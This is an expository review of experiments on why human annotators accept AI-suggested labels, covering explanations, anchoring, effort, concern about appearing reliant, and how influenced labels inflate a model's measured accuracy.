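An explanation can also make an AI seem less competent. Before the insect study, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated AI (*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*). The labels were right either 70% or 95% of the time. A third of the students saw only the labels. Another third also saw highlights on telling features such as the eyes, ears and snout, as if these had led to the label. The rest saw highlights on patches of fur or the background. The researchers drew all the highlights by hand and checked with 14 other people that the first kind explained the labels clearly better than the second.

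The students then predicted whether the system would correctly label each of 50 new photographs, and afterward estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen the meaningless highlights predicted fewer correct labels than either other group, and gave a lower percentage than those who had seen no highlights. The meaningful highlights didn't make the system seem more accurate than showing the labels alone did.

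The students could tell cats from dogs themselves, so they had seen exactly how often the system was right. Their lower predictions could still be sensible, because a system that recognises dogs by the grass behind them may well fail on a dog indoors, even if it did well on 40 photographs. This explains their lower overall estimate less convincingly if they thought that question was about the labels they had already seen.

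Nourani and colleagues point out that a meaningless highlight may truthfully show how a model works, so an honest explanation could make people underrate an accurate system. The study had only about ten students for each combination of accuracy and explanation, so it could have missed a modest benefit from good explanations. As in the insect study, participants didn't choose labels of their own, so the results can't show whether acceptance would have changed.

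*Prompting in the Dark* (2025) studied people labelling text with an LLM's help. Those who saw the LLM's explanations agreed more with its labels, and therefore with one another. The paper warns of over-reliance and notes that reading and checking written explanations is hard work.

Explanations don't always make people more confident. In the fact-checking experiment from *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who read an LLM's explanation were less confident than people who read retrieved passages, whether they were right or wrong.

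### Liking an AI's manner, and disliking its values

People can prefer an AI's labels without thinking them more accurate. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), disabled people read short stories and marked phrases that demeaned disabled people, explained the problem and suggested a correction. The researchers merged these human annotations into one set per story by hand-editing summaries that GPT-4o had drafted. Separately, GPT-4o annotated the stories. Just over 100 other disabled people judged the two sets, believing that an AI had produced both.

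Participants agreed with the AI's annotations and the human ones equally often, 72.3% of the time on average. But 43.9% preferred the AI's annotations, 23.4% preferred the human ones, and the rest had no preference. Since participants thought both sets came from an AI, the preference can't be due to the word "AI". They praised the AI's plain language and consistency, and complained that the human explanations were wordy and sometimes didn't match the corrections. Some of that inconsistency may have come from merging several people's work.

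The AI's annotations were also more tentative, with phrases such as "may reinforce stereotypes", while the human ones were blunt. So assertive wording isn't always an advantage, at least on a subjective task where readers can form their own view. Annotators choosing an AI for their next batch may likewise pick the one whose writing is more pleasant to read.

Information about an AI's values can also change how much people rely on it. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts with GPT-4o's autocomplete suggestions. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, such as how important it rated family, work and religion. The researchers made the chart from GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions.

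The AI's share of the final text was about 20% lower on average in the three groups that saw such a chart than in the group that saw none. The drop was significant only among people who saw the chart before answering the survey questions themselves, from 0.364 to 0.238. The proportion of suggestions that people accepted didn't change significantly in any group.

Gao and colleagues found that among people who saw a chart, those whose values differed more from the AI's relied on it less, which suggests they cared whether it shared their outlook. But showing people their own values next to the AI's had no significant effect on reliance, which is hard to explain if a difference in outlook was the main reason they relied on it less. Gao and colleagues didn't measure perceived competence, and the chart contained nothing about how well the AI writes.

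## Reasons for accepting suggestions other than belief in the AI's skill

If annotators accept nearly everything an AI suggests, a project manager may conclude that they think highly of it. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Annotators often give the AI's label because the AI suggested it.
2. They want their labels to be correct.
3. Someone who wants a correct label gives up their own answer only if they think the AI's label is more likely to be right.
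4. Someone who often thinks so must believe that the AI is skilled at the task.

Agreeing with an AI's suggestions doesn't necessarily show that annotators think it is skilled. Their labels can match the AI's because they would have chosen the same ones anyway. They may care more about finishing early or impressing an employer than about being correct. Anchoring on a suggestion may change what they think their own answer is, so they never feel they are giving one up. Annotators who expect to do badly alone should usually accept labels even from an AI they think is mediocre.

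### Suggested themes for conversations about vaccines

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured how much suggestions shift labels on a subjective task. They hired 410 Prolific workers and mainly used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York in 2022 about health and vaccine decisions. Each worker read about 20 excerpts and ticked whichever of 20 themes applied, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five workers labelled each excerpt, and a theme became the crowd's label if at least three chose it.

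One group worked without suggestions. Three others saw the themes that GPT-4, a 2023 model, had picked for each excerpt. The page listed them as "Suggested tags" or "Suggested tags from AI", or highlighted them among the answer options.

| Workers (of five) who chose GPT-4's label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
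| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

These are shares of GPT-4's labels, and a majority vote can make individual workers look more compliant than they are. The share that the average worker chose is the mean of five figures: the shares chosen by at least one, two, three, four and five workers. The paper gives only the last three, but the first two must lie between the figure for at least three workers and 100%. The average worker therefore chose between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and between 65% and 78% with them.

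Workers also said whether the suggestions for each excerpt were "overall", "somewhat" or "not" helpful and accurate. Scored as 2, 1 and 0, their answers averaged 1.24. Anchoring need not explain why the overlap was as high as 81–87% when these ratings seem lukewarm. Someone who thought that about three in four of the labels were right could reasonably call them somewhat accurate and accept about that share, which is close to what individuals seem to have done.

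The three formats are better evidence. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI made no notable difference to their ratings, and the overlap stayed high in every format, so workers did not need to hold beliefs about AI specifically to accept the labels. They may still have trusted the source, since "suggested tags" on an employer's form presumably come from someone who knows the job. Highlighting the labels produced the highest rate of unanimous agreement (38%), although workers rated highlighted labels no better than plain text. Something other than their opinion of the labels may therefore have raised agreement, but the researchers tested the 38% only against the 8% for people without suggestions.

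Some of the shift may come from corrected oversights rather than bias. With 20 themes to keep in mind, people overlook some that apply, and a suggestion reminds them. The unaided crowd gave the theme "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while the crowd that saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text gave it to 19. The other 15 could be oversights that the suggestions corrected, or GPT-4 may have applied the theme more loosely than people do. There are no gold labels to determine which explanation is right.

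### Grading a model against labels it influenced

Whatever caused the shift, it distorts any test of the AI that uses the resulting labels. Researchers often score a model with F1, which is twice the number of labels that the model and the answer key share, divided by the total number of labels in both. A perfect match scores 1. The same GPT-4 labels averaged 0.47 across the 20 themes when scored against the unaided crowd's labels, and 0.79 when scored against the labels of workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text.

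An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose GPT-4 gives a theme to 20 excerpts and the unaided crowd gives it to 14, with 8 in common:

F1 = (2 × 8) / (20 + 14) = 0.47

Now suppose that a crowd that sees the suggestions keeps those 14 labels but also adds the theme to 9 of the 12 excerpts where only GPT-4 had used it. The crowd's total rises to 23 and the number in common to 17:

F1 = (2 × 17) / (20 + 23) = 0.79

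The share of GPT-4's labels that the crowd also gives rises from 40% to 85%, in line with the experiment. This simplifies the real scores, which are averages over themes of very different sizes, but the mechanism is the same. The score of Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when it was measured against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

The unaided crowd's labels aren't a perfect standard either, since workers often disagreed with one another, so 0.47 may underrate GPT-4. But 0.79 can't be taken as its true score, because part of that figure comes from comparing GPT-4's labels with its own suggestions that annotators had accepted. If a project quoted such a score to its next annotators as the AI's accuracy, they would think more highly of the AI because earlier annotators had accepted its suggestions.

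### Smaller shifts among people who edit

People sometimes rework a suggestion instead of simply accepting or rejecting it, and those who do may be less prone to drift towards the suggestions. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, ran a pilot with 18 university volunteers and surveillance-style videos. Each volunteer labelled ten videos, marking when events began and ended, what they were, and whether they were normal or abnormal. For five of the videos, the volunteers started from a model's segments and labels.

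With this help, the volunteers averaged 146 seconds per video instead of 190, or 23% less. They also agreed with one another slightly more (0.67 against 0.62 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their start and end times for events differed less, but the variety of event labels they used hardly changed. They left only 24% of the suggested segments untouched, moved the boundaries of 65% and relabelled half.

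Gutiérrez and colleagues also compared each person's labels with a consensus for that video. People scored 0.64 with suggestions and 0.63 without, so the researchers saw no large shift away from human judgement. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the consensus pooled all six people's labels for the video, including those of people who had seen the suggestions. If the suggestions shifted those people's labels in one direction, they shifted the consensus too. Comparing against a consensus of only the unaided labels would have been a fairer test. The volunteers also deleted none of the suggested segments. They changed a great deal, but always started from the model's structure, as one would expect if the suggestions acted as an anchor.

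Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, came closer to removing deference as a cause of acceptance. Nine experts in medicine or teaching marked the steps of reasoning in students' written diagnoses. Five of them saw suggestions from a small neural network, with instructions to accept a suggestion only if they would have marked the same thing without it, so an annotator who followed the instructions would not defer to the model, however good they thought it was.

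The five experts accepted a little over half of the suggestions. They sped up more than their colleagues did, relative to their own earlier work (by 35% against 21% in medicine, and 20% against 11% in teaching). Both groups had matched the model's labels about equally well before the suggestions began, but afterward agreement with the model was about 0.1 higher among the experts who saw them, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Schulz and colleagues call this bias negligible, since experts with and without suggestions still agreed with each other as well as two unaided experts did. That is fair for a project that wants good labels, but the small shift toward the model's labels still helps explain acceptance, because belief in the model's skill should have played no part in it. With so few experts, though, the shift could come from the habits of one or two people.

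### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

If a suggestion works as an anchor, people who commit to their own answer first should be better at resisting a wrong suggestion. Some experiments support this. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes one by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who answered before seeing an AI's wrong answer did better and followed it less often. In another, by Green and Chen (2019), people estimated the risk that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. They were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing an algorithm's.

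Agudo and colleagues' own results are less encouraging. In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. The researchers made up an AI's ratings, which fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, then gave their own judgement with the rating hidden. The other group judged first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it.

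In the third case, 66% of people who had not yet seen the AI's rating judged in line with the statements, compared with 37% of those who had. This shows that wrong advice does harm, but it is little evidence of whether it matters if people judge before seeing the rating, because it compares people who had seen the advice with people who hadn't. Testing that requires comparing the answers both groups gave when they could see the rating. Among people who had judged first, 43% of those answers were right, compared with 34% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.256).

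Few people in either group accepted the wrong rating outright (10 of 74 who judged first, and 15 of 76 who didn't). The others who got it wrong, nearly half of each group, chose "medium". Anchoring would produce that, but so would a sensible guess that the AI might know something the witnesses didn't. The researchers also asked how confident people were in the AI, but dropped the question from their next experiment because it had not affected the results. Each person saw only one wrong rating, so this is weak evidence that belief didn't matter.

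In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers gave their own judgements of nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. A wrong AI rating moved those judgements by about ten points. For example, when the statements pointed to innocence, people put the probability of guilt at 18 before seeing the rating and at 28 after. But whether people judged before or after seeing the rating again made no detectable difference to acceptance. Of those who saw the rating first, 24% accepted at least one of the three wrong ratings, compared with 21% of those who judged first (p = 0.545).

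The three experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) also found no overall benefit from delaying advice. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a face-recognition network that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In the first experiment, 80 people did equally well whether they saw the network's answer with every pair or only when they asked for it. They asked on 27% of pairs, and followed the advice more often when they had asked. In the second, a similarity score was no more useful when it appeared only on request than when it was always shown.

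In the third, 86 people answered first on some pairs and saw the advice only if it contradicted them. They switched in 44% of those disagreements. They accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of decisions, compared with 2.1% when the advice appeared with the photographs. But on another 1.9% of pairs, they made the same mistake as the network on their own and so never saw the advice. Including those pairs, their final answers matched the network's errors on 2.8% of pairs, slightly more often than when the advice was there from the start. If anchoring were the cause, these matches should have been more common when people saw the advice from the start.

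Part of the apparent benefit of answering first may therefore come from how the results are counted. Anchoring probably affects answers most when the item leaves the answer open, as with themes in a conversation, and least when people can compare two faces or weigh one-sided testimony. That would explain the mixed results, but none of these experiments varied how open the question was.

### Saving effort

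Checking a suggestion takes time, and an annotator who earns a fixed amount per item may gain nothing by it. Suppose a worker values an hour at $10, needs ten seconds to check a label, and catches 80% of the wrong ones. Checking then costs about 2.8 cents. Suppose also that each correct label earns a bonus of 10 cents. If the worker thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, checking brings in

0.40 × 0.80 × 10 = 3.2 cents

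and is worth the trouble. If the worker thinks the AI is right 85% of the time, it brings in 1.2 cents, and accepting without looking pays better. If there is no bonus and nobody reviews the labels, accepting without looking pays better even with an AI that the worker thinks is usually wrong.

Saving effort and believing in the AI's skill are separate reasons to accept a suggestion only when annotators aren't rewarded for accuracy. When they are rewarded, a high opinion of the AI makes skipping the check seem safe. The effort of rejecting a suggestion also matters, since Beck and colleagues' annotators rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type in a correction.

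Crowd workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* don't seem to have accepted GPT-4's suggested themes to save time. They spent 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions, 78 or 79 seconds with suggestions as text, and 66 seconds with highlighted suggestions. Answering an extra question about the suggestions accounts for some of the difference, but workers who accepted labels to finish faster would probably not have taken longer. They may still have accepted suggestions to save mental effort, which completion times don't measure.

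In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) examined whether 18 people with medical training, mostly third- or fourth-year medical students, took shortcuts when labelling hospital notes. Participants marked medical terms and matched each one to one of more than 400,000 concepts. In the first stage, a program listed ten candidate concepts for each marked term. Picking a correct concept from the list took about two seconds. When the list didn't include the right concept, labelling the term took about ten seconds, but participants still searched for a better match more than 80% of the time instead of simply taking the nearest option.

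For some participants, the researchers also removed correct concepts that the program had found. On those terms, people searched only 73% of the time and more often settled for a poor match. Levy and colleagues think participants had learned which terms the program could handle, so they assumed no better concept existed. If so, these errors did come from a belief in the program's competence with particular kinds of term.

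In the second stage, the program filled in many terms and concepts in advance, and participants could accept each with a single click. They accepted over 99% of the correct ones. When the concept was wrong, the typical participant accepted it 17% of the time. Ten people accepted "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. Participants who worked very fast tended to make more errors, but the rate at which participants accepted wrong concepts had no clear connection with how good they had been at the task before. That rate ranged from 8% to 58%.

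The larger effect was on terms the program had left unmarked. People who worked with suggestions marked 58% of these, against 74% for people without. Compared with their own first-stage results, people with suggestions marked 12% fewer such terms, while the others marked 4% more. Only three people worked without suggestions in this stage, so the comparison between groups is shaky, but all except one of those with suggestions did worse than before. They hadn't noticed this, and in the survey afterwards they all thought the suggestions had made the remaining terms easier to mark.

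Tiredness, a wish to finish, or a belief that the program had found nearly everything could explain this. One participant called the marked sections "fairly comprehensive". A switch rate would not measure this problem, because it counts only what annotators do with suggestions, and the harm came from places that had none.

### Being seen to rely on the AI

Almog designed the experiment with blurred photographs to isolate people's concern about how they look to others. In July 2025 he hired 450 freelancers in the United States through Upwork, paid each $10, and told them all that the AI was 85% accurate. They knew that a human-resources specialist would score them and that 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay.

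For a third of the freelancers, the specialist saw only how many of their final answers were right. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's. All the freelancers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate each freelancer would be at the same task with the same AI, so they should have gained nothing by looking independent.

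| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched, share of all photographs | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, share of disagreements | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answers right | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The small difference in first answers could be due to chance, but the drops in switching and final accuracy are both significant. Participants were randomly assigned to groups and all read the same accuracy figure, so the groups should have thought equally well of the AI. Visibility changed how often they accepted its suggestions without giving them any new reason to doubt it. None of the anchoring or effort studies offers such clean evidence for a cause other than belief.

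Almog explains the result as a shift in the threshold for switching, which for a worker who wants only to be right is the AI's accuracy, k. Now suppose that a worker with confidence p in their own answer expects the evaluator to add one point for each correct answer and subtract λ points for each visible switch. Switching changes the expected score by

(k − p) − λ

so it pays only when p is below k − λ. With k at 0.85 and λ at 0.10, the threshold drops from 85% to 75%. A worker who is 80% sure of "dog" then keeps it, giving up a five-point better chance of being right in order to look less dependent.

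To test whether workers would impose such a penalty themselves, Almog had 93 of the rehired freelancers, all of whom had worked under the visible conditions, score the records of 20 others. The scorers' pay depended partly on their eventual partner's accuracy. One more percentage point of accuracy raised a record's score by about 1 point, while one more percentage point of switching to the AI lowered it by 0.36. Three extra switches therefore lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. If freelancers expected the specialist to judge the same way, λ would be 0.36 and the threshold would drop to 49%.

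The model gets the direction of the effect right but fits the accuracy results less well. Under the model, workers who lower their threshold should give up only the switches they have most reason to doubt, which should reduce their accuracy little. Almog simulated workers in the hidden group cancelling 14% of their switches at random. Their gain from the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the 20.3 points that workers in the visible groups gained. Visibility seems to have made people reject suggestions more or less at random, perhaps because their confidence was a poor guide to which of their own answers were right.

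To reassure them, half of the freelancers whose reliance was visible were also told that the specialist knew of their strong record on Upwork, but they switched no more often than the rest. Almog also examined what the freelancers feared by letting everyone choose a compliment for their public feedback. When the feedback would not mention how much they had used the AI, 12% chose "confidence in your own judgment", compared with 26% when they thought it would. The instructions had just reminded this second group that heavy reliance might worry future employers, which may have caused some of the fear.

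Concern about image made people in this experiment accept fewer suggestions, so the experiment shows more directly that low acceptance needn't mean a low opinion of the AI. By the same formula, λ is negative if a manager rewards AI use, and annotators should then accept some suggestions they think are probably wrong. Almog did not test that case. Image also doesn't explain most of the switching, since freelancers still changed their answers in more than half of the disagreements when they knew someone was counting.

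### Telling the causes apart

A project could separate these causes by randomly varying one feature of the work for each of them while keeping the items and the suggested labels the same:

| Cause | What the project varies |
|---|---|
| Perceived competence | A stated accuracy of 60% or 90% |
| Anchoring | A label from the AI, or one that annotators know came from a coin toss |
| Effort | One click to replace a label, or a typed correction |
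| Image | A reviewer who sees only accuracy, or also sees switches |

The project can state both accuracies truthfully if it has two real models and uses only items on which they give the same label, as Yin and colleagues did. The coin toss works best with two possible labels, because the coin then picks the AI's label on about half the items, and only those items count. Nobody can think a coin is skilled, so if annotators choose its label more often than people who see no label do, anchoring is the likely cause. Showing some annotators the label before their first answer and others after it would also show how much the label's influence depends on order.

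Testing every combination of these changes lets each annotator count towards every comparison. Almog detected a difference of eight percentage points in switching with about 450 people, and a similar number should be enough to detect an effect of that size from any one change. Finding out whether the effect of one cause depends on another takes about four times as many people for a difference of the same size. The larger sample is worthwhile for effort and belief, because an annotator who thinks well of the AI has more reason to skip the check.

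If the project also asks annotators how many of the AI's labels they expect to be right, the stated accuracy should change those estimates, but requiring a typed correction or having a reviewer watch should not. If annotators who know that a reviewer is counting their switches also come to think the AI is worse, then image affects acceptance partly by changing perceived competence, and the two are not competing explanations.
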